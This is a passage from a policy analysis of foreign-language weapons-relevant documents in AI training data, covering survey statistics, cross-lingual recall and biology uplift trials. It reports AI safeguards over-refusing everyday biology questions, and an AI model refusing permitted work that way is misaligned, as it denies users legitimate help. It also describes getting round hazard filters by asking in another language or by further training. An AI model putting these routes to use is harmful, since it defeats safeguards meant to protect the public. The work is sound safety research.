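| Total | 5,000 | 3,000 | | 150 |

The corpus has captured 850 of the 5,000 documents, or 17%. Applying that rate to the 3,000 without an English equivalent gives 510, more than three times the correct answer. The estimate is too high because the documents that are easiest to capture are also the most likely to have an English equivalent. This is probably true of real literature too, since open journals tend to have more international readers than theses do. A survey can reduce the error by making a separate estimate for each language and type of document, then adding them up.

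### Which factor drives the uncertainty

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor that matters most is the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. The ranges below are invented, but they roughly reflect how much anyone knows about each factor.

| Factor | Central value | Range | Result if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | 10 million | 8–12 million | 120–180 |
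| *h* | 0.05% | 0.005%–0.5% | 15–1,500 |
| *u* | 60% | 30%–90% | 75–225 |
| *c* | 5% | 1%–30% | 30–900 |

Catalogues give a fairly good estimate of *N*. Specialists know little about *u*, but it can't exceed 100%, so the true value can be at most two thirds higher than a central estimate of 60%. The estimate of *h* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

Setting every factor to its lowest value gives about 1 document, and setting every factor to its highest gives 16,200. That range is too wide, because four independent estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on statistical limits for rare events, makes the similar point that combining several pessimistic limits produces a result more pessimistic than any of them was meant to be.

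A better method is to treat the errors as independent and add up the squares of the logarithms of the four ratios:

(ln 1.5)² + (ln 100)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 30)² ≈ 0.2 + 21.2 + 1.2 + 11.6 ≈ 34.2

The square root is about 5.8, so the top of the combined range is about 345 times the bottom, or roughly 8 to 2,600 documents. The weapons-relevant share accounts for 62% of the total and capture for 34%, so better data on *N* would make almost no difference.

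Uncertainty about capture is also easier to reduce. A developer can search its own corpus for a particular document, so it could be much more certain of *c* than outsiders are. The value of *h* is harder to estimate because it depends on a judgement about what counts. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that official bodies began calling for reviews of sensitive biology in the early 2000s but gave little public explanation of how reviewers made their assessments. A survey team would therefore have to work out most of its own criteria.

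### False alarms

Nobody can read ten million documents, so a survey needs an automatic detector. Weapons-relevant documents are so rare that even a good detector will flag far more harmless documents than relevant ones.

Let *d* be the share of relevant documents that the detector flags and *f* the share of other documents that it flags by mistake. The share of its flags that are right is then

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

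With *h* at 0.05%, *d* at 90% and *f* at 1%, about 4% of flagged documents are flagged correctly. In the invented system of ten million documents, the detector correctly flags 4,500 and wrongly flags 99,950.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained the same problem for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In one of his examples, a medical test is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and only about 1% of the people who test positive have the disease.

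Axelsson showed that the reliability of a flag depends much more on false alarms than on missed cases. Finding every relevant document would raise the share of correct flags only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 31%. He also expected security staff who saw too many false alarms to start ignoring real alarms, and people checking documents could just as easily do the same.

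A survey team could try to correct the total mathematically instead of checking the flags. If *q* is the share of all documents that the detector flags, then

*h* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example, *q* is 1.0445%, and the formula correctly gives 0.05%. But if *f* is really 1.04% instead of 1%, the answer falls to 0.005%. The correction is useless unless the team knows *f* very precisely. Measuring *f* to within 0.01 percentage points would require nearly 4 million labelled documents.

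Checking a random sample of the flagged documents works much better. If experts checked 1,000 of the 104,450, they would expect to find about 43 relevant ones. Scaling that up gives an estimate of between 3,200 and 5,800 relevant documents among all those flagged, which is quite a useful range.

But this doesn't show how many relevant documents the detector missed. In the example, it missed 500, scattered among almost 9.9 million unflagged documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis had no convincing way to look for misses in their survey, so they call their figure a lower bound. A team could test its detector on documents that experts already know to be relevant, but those documents may be easier to detect than the unknown ones.

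### How many documents to read

Suppose the experts read 600 random documents and find nothing weapons-relevant. It would be wrong to conclude that the system contains none. If the true share is *h*, the probability of finding none in *n* documents is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *h* gives approximately

*h* = 3 / *n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might think it never happened. The rule gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If none of 600 sampled documents is relevant, the limit is 0.5%, or 50,000 documents in a system of ten million, which is ten times the number in the invented example. At the example's rate of 0.05%, a sample of 600 would contain no relevant documents 74% of the time.

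The 0.5% limit is not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such limits for caution can backfire in further calculations, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and use everything already known about the rate. For a survey like this, that could include results from similar databases and specialists' opinions, as long as the team explains how much they affect the answer.

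Reading more documents improves the estimate only slowly, because each factor in the formula leaves fewer documents for measuring the next. With the example's numbers, a sample of 200,000, as large as the one from Dolma, would contain about 100 weapons-relevant documents. Of these, 60 would have no English equivalent, and only three of those 60 would be in the corpus. Each document in the sample represents 50 in the whole system, so three documents give the correct answer of 150. But a count of three is also consistent with a true total anywhere from about 30 to 440.

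A team can find more relevant documents for the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily from those likely to be relevant, then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose a first screen keeps 4.5% of the documents, as Sharma and colleagues' term list did, and that these include 90% of the relevant ones. One in 100 of the kept documents is then relevant, so experts can find 100 relevant documents by reading about 10,000 instead of 200,000. They still have to sample the documents the screen rejected, because it may miss more relevant ones in some languages than in others.

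Screening by website is less promising. Nikolaev and Mattheis found that the extremist and hateful texts confirmed by close reading each came from a different website. Weapons-relevant documents may be more concentrated, but a team that assumed so from the start would miss any that appeared on other websites.

### Keeping the survey from becoming a catalogue

A successful survey would identify weapons-relevant documents that have no English equivalent. A list of them would be very useful to people trying to build weapons, so the team has to decide at the start who may see individual documents and what it will publish.

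The American Society for Microbiology has a model for this review. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how the society's 16 journals check manuscripts for dual-use concerns. Software looks for worrying words and phrases, and people answer a set of questions about each manuscript. The editor-in-chief reviews any flagged manuscript, which may also go to a committee that includes current and former members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board. Few manuscripts should need to go to the committee.

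A survey could use similar stages, with reviewers who had passed a background check. The reviewers would need to know both the language and the subject, as the failure to catch dangerous files among the Iraqi documents showed. Mattheis could not classify four of the 30 texts because they dealt with local politics outside Europe and the English-speaking world. Any AI model used in the screening should run on the team's own computers so that no outside company receives the documents.

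The team also needs to measure how well its reviewers agree. Schuerger and colleagues had each of their experts label the same 50 documents. Agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. When Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times on the same papers, agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the criterion.

The published results should be totals and ranges for broad groups, such as all chemistry in one language over several decades. Even without titles, a table showing two relevant theses from one university in one year would identify them almost as well as a citation would. Statistical offices handle the same problem in census data by merging small groups or rounding the numbers. The team should also avoid ranking databases by their share of weapons-relevant documents, since that would show readers where to look.

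Search terms and detailed criteria should stay private as well. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code but redacted the definitions of dangerous content from the AI instructions they published. Nikolaev and Mattheis printed the texts that Mattheis had read, which lets readers dispute the judgements. That is valuable in a study of extremist speech, but nobody could responsibly print weapons-relevant documents.

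### Replication

Outsiders can't properly check a survey whose criteria are private. This is a serious problem because the choice of definition can change the result severalfold. If two teams keep their criteria private and get different values of *h*, readers can't tell whether the literatures differ or only the definitions do.

Withholding details also goes against scientific custom. Satyanarayana (2011), in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is". According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, journal editors who receive worrying papers on altered viruses have almost always published them in full, often with an editorial about their scientific value. When Gordon and colleagues described the microbiology society's journals, those journals had never rejected or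 redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns.

But those editors were dealing with experiments, which other scientists can use only if they know the methods and results. The useful result of a survey is a number, which readers can use without seeing the documents surveyed.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of AI models trained on protein sequences, offers a reasonable compromise on what to publish. It reports that further training can undo the effect of data filtering in these models with fairly few resources. The researchers kept back the trained models, the filtered and withheld data, and the fine-tuning code. They disclosed their public data sources, training settings and scoring methods, which they say are enough to reproduce the results.

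A survey team could publish its sampling plan, error rates and level of agreement between reviewers. It could also run the whole procedure on a harmless subject, such as methods of drying fruit, and release everything from that trial, including the documents and search terms. Outsiders could then test the procedure, though not how well it works on weapons-relevant text.

For the real survey, a second group of vetted reviewers could label the same documents without seeing the first group's answers. Publishing both results would show how much depends on the reviewers. The two groups might still share a mistake, such as a poor list of Persian terms, and readers would have to trust whoever chose the reviewers. Despite these limitations, the survey would be worth doing. The plausible answers in the invented example run from about 8 documents to 2,600, so even a result that was wrong by a factor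 of two would greatly narrow the range.

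## Whether this material adds to what English sources give

The fourth premise is that a document lets a person do more, with the model's help, than English sources would allow. This can be false even if the document has no English equivalent and is in a training corpus. It depends on what else the person could use and whether a shortage of text is the main obstacle.

### Why the addition may be small

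Someone stuck on a difficult step needs only one method that works. If an English paper describes a dip that stops apple slices from browning, a fruit company with that paper gains little from a Russian drying schedule that does the same, even if no English text contains the schedule. A non-English text therefore adds much only where English sources offer no workable method, or only a far harder one. Such gaps are probably uncommon, because the English literature is huge and researchers elsewhere follow it closely, but nobody appears to have surveyed them.

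States also use classification and pre-publication review to keep much of their most dangerous work out of print. The work they release is probably less useful to a weapons effort than the work they withhold, although these checks are likely less effective for dual-use research from civilian laboratories.

The most developed argument is that the main obstacle is skill rather than information. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, divide tacit knowledge into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge could in principle be written down, but people don't do so because they are unable or unwilling, or because it isn't practical. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill gained through practice. Communal tacit knowledge comes from specialists in different fields working together. A careful author can write down some weak tacit knowledge, but a document can't replace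 practice or a team.

The history of state programmes supports this view. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, compares the American and Soviet biological programmes, partly through interviews with their former staff. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, quote the book's description of written documents as "incomplete reservoirs of knowledge". Scientists adapt a protocol to their own laboratory and rarely record the changes. Poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority held the American programme back. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages and secrecy led staff to concentrate on "correct" procedures and even to fake results. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure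 were not enough.

This is good evidence that a document alone doesn't produce a weapon. It is weaker evidence that an extra document is worthless, because the Soviet programme produced agents in very large quantities despite its problems, and both programmes were trying to build military weapons on a scale that a small group would not need.

The argument that text hardly matters applies equally to English documents, so it would also mean that an English hazard filter achieves little. Anyone who thinks such a filter is worth having already accepts that text can make a difference. Theses in other languages are a plausible place to find weak tacit knowledge that somebody wrote down.

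### How an English filter changes the comparison

In an unfiltered corpus, a Russian paper that repeats an English one adds almost nothing. Once an English-only filter has removed the English paper, the Russian one may be the only remaining source of that knowledge in the corpus. The second premise, that no English equivalent exists, then no longer matters for the model. Every captured document counts, so in the invented survey with 5,000 weapons-relevant documents, the number of concern rises from 150 to 850.

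The English paper is still on the web, though, so training a model on a Russian version gives no new information to someone who can find and understand the English one. The model offers that person convenience and explanation. Developers who filter training data are betting that this kind of help matters, especially for open-weight models.

### Recalling in English what a model read in another language

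Captured Russian text undermines the filter only if the model can reproduce its content for the person asking. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of recall with facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, which include Chinese and Japanese but not Russian or Persian.

The questions came from a sample of 100 articles per language, each with at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. The language model Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators discarded unsuitable questions, leaving 384, and checked the translations into the other languages. One question was who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German films. The models being tested had to answer from memory.

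The overall score is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly both in the language asked and in the original language. The transfer score divides the same count of correct answers by the number of questions the model got right in the original language. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score therefore gives the share of facts the model knew in the original language.

| Model | Overall score | Transfer score | Known in the original language (calculated) |
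|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

The transfer scores are slightly inflated because they appear to include questions asked in the original language, which count as successful transfers by definition. Without those questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score would fall from 65.0% to about 62%.

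Facts transferred much more easily between languages that share a script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked in Indonesian. This suggests that Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Persian facts would reach English less often than the average rate. But Hindi facts reached most languages in the Latin alphabet easily, so script doesn't fully explain the differences. In one family of models, transfer improved with size up to 14 billion parameters but little beyond that, while the number of facts the models knew kept growing.

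Newer work shows that some facts a model seems to lack are stored in it but hard to retrieve. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on the same questions. Working through a question in other languages raised the models' accuracy by up to 21 percentage points, without retraining or outside information. One of the better strategies produced correct answers to 53.1% of the questions. That figure can't be compared with the transfer scores above, because it doesn't require a correct answer in the original language.

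These results look far better than the 5.9% that Gaber and colleagues measured in their larger model for the value of a foreign-language exposure relative to a native one. The two findings are compatible if the Wikipedia facts are common in training data. At a rate of 5.9%, 1,000 foreign documents are worth about 59 native ones, which may be enough for a model to learn a fact. Goldman and colleagues assume that their facts appeared many times in training, since developers often repeat Wikipedia and the articles had regular readers. An obscure thesis has neither advantage, and a single foreign document is worth only about a seventeenth of a native one.

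The single-language articles are also an imperfect stand-in for facts absent from other languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) describes their content as "unavailable or unpopular in other languages". If the content is only unpopular, a model may have been trained on it in English too, and the test would overstate transfer.

Another reason models would probably do worse on weapons-relevant material than on the test questions is that a procedure contains many details, whereas each question has one short answer. Goldman and colleagues also left out scientific facts. If a model had a 65% chance of recalling each of ten details, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. Real details are not independent, and a model can fill in some from general knowledge, but a plausible procedure with two wrong numbers may be useless.

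Transfer between languages may improve. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word in their training text with an English counterpart, so that both languages used the same tokens. This raised the value of a foreign-language exposure from 0.9% to 12.6% of a native-language one. Developers have good reason to pursue such methods because users benefit when a model knows the same things in every language.

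A person can also get around weak transfer between languages by translating the question into Russian and the answer back into English, so weak transfer is a poor safeguard against anyone who suspects the model knows more in another language.

### Machine translation for human readers

Cheap translation also lets people read foreign documents directly. Goldman and colleagues tested the equivalent for a model by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant passage in its original language, which raised its transfer score from 62.3% to 96.0%. The test was easy because the passage was short and contained the answer. A long scanned thesis with broken tables would be harder. But people can now read most modern text in languages they don't know, with some inconvenience.

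The main difficulty for a reader is then finding out that a document exists and getting a copy. If the text is openly available and easy to find, a model that memorised it adds little, because the reader can translate the original and get the details more reliably. A model could add more if the document has gone offline, or if the reader would never have thought to look for it, but models seldom memorise such obscure documents well.

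A chemist who reads Chinese does not need a model to translate a Chinese text, so how much the text adds depends on whether the model's user can already read it, as well as on what the text says.

### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

A good translation doesn't teach anyone to carry out a procedure. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a 2014 study of synthetic biology, points out that concern about misuse rises if engineering removes the need for tacit knowledge and falls if that need remains. The same reasoning applies to AI that can troubleshoot laboratory work. According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has argued that AI does not remove the need for tacit knowledge, because new tools require new expertise.

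AI clearly helps with written tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered, although the experts had no AI and less time. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help, so the novices were not using them as effectively as possible.

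By early 2025, one model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear how much such a score meant for a beginner working in a laboratory (METR, 2026). The results in real laboratories are much less striking, and the earlier trials were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants that found no evidence of benefit and one with ten whose results favoured AI but were inconclusive because the trial was so small.

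*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

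So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Participants with AI generally got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show movements that text can only describe.

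*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later joint study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, gives a different reason for the weak result, based on participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, 12 people with AI succeeded. The original coding implied that 56 had reached the hands-on stage with the right materials, a success rate of 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the rate may have been as high as 41%. Wrong advice from the models caused some of the failures. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think new trials could find a larger benefit.

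*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that people lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. The trial partly supports this. More than half of each group grew cells to the required standard, but very few completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks.

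AI advice seems to be weakest where expertise is hardest to acquire. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, found that models did worse on tasks that needed tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the best approach. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which five teams of non-experts used the model to develop attack scenarios on paper. By their own judgement, the teams got moderate to high benefit from the model at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

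*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against comparing these estimates directly, because the studies range from written tests to laboratory work. It also distinguishes a person working alone, who still has to carry out the physical work, from an organised group, which can pool skills and equipment and so get more use from the same information. None of the trials tested whether documents in other languages made a difference.

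Better AI help makes those foreign documents more useful, because a model can explain unclear steps and suggest what went wrong, but also less necessary, because a good model can work out some missing details itself. In the SecureBio and RAND study, for example, participants could have found the right material choices by examining the data they already had. Details learned only through months of failed experiments are much harder to replace. Reviewers of Claude Mythos 5 praised its help "within the bounds of published knowledge", which suggests that the range of texts available to a model still matters. Foreign documents will probably lose value as models improve, except for those that record hard-won practical experience.

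### The costs of removing foreign-language science

The crudest way to deal with the risk is to leave languages other than English almost entirely out of the corpus, as Dolma does for different reasons. Speakers of those languages then get a worse model. Weak transfer between languages limits the danger, but it also makes this loss larger. A model that has read no Persian medical text can't be relied on to recall the same facts from English when someone asks in Persian. Oji and colleagues found that only 39.9% of the facts in their test carried over from English to Persian.

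A hazard filter for each language would do less damage, but it would still remove many harmless documents. At the error rates in the invented survey, it would discard about 22 harmless documents for every weapons-relevant one. With a 1% false alarm rate, it would remove roughly 13,500 of the documents labelled Persian in FinePDFs. Its errors would probably be concentrated in medicine, microbiology and veterinary science, where harmless papers most resemble dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues found almost no loss of general knowledge after filtering, but their corpus was in English, which usually has several documents on a subject where a smaller language may have only one.

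Hazard filters are especially likely to remove public-health knowledge, because reports of local outbreaks, such as the Chinese papers on H5N1 in pigs, contain the kind of vocabulary these filters screen for. A model trained on such reports might help a health agency notice an outbreak it would otherwise miss. Removing them could also deprive doctors of information about diseases and treatments that matter mainly in one region.

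There is little direct evidence on how large these losses would be. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an analogous case, in which the company's safeguards had been switching users to a less capable model after biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. In the company's tests, a revision cut these switches by about 85%. Anthropic could correct those safeguards with an update because they act on a user's questions, but a developer who removes documents before training has to train the model further to restore the knowledge.

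The developer could recover some of the loss by letting the model search medical sources in the user's language. It would need to limit which sources the model can open, since an unrestricted search could also retrieve the documents that the filter removed.
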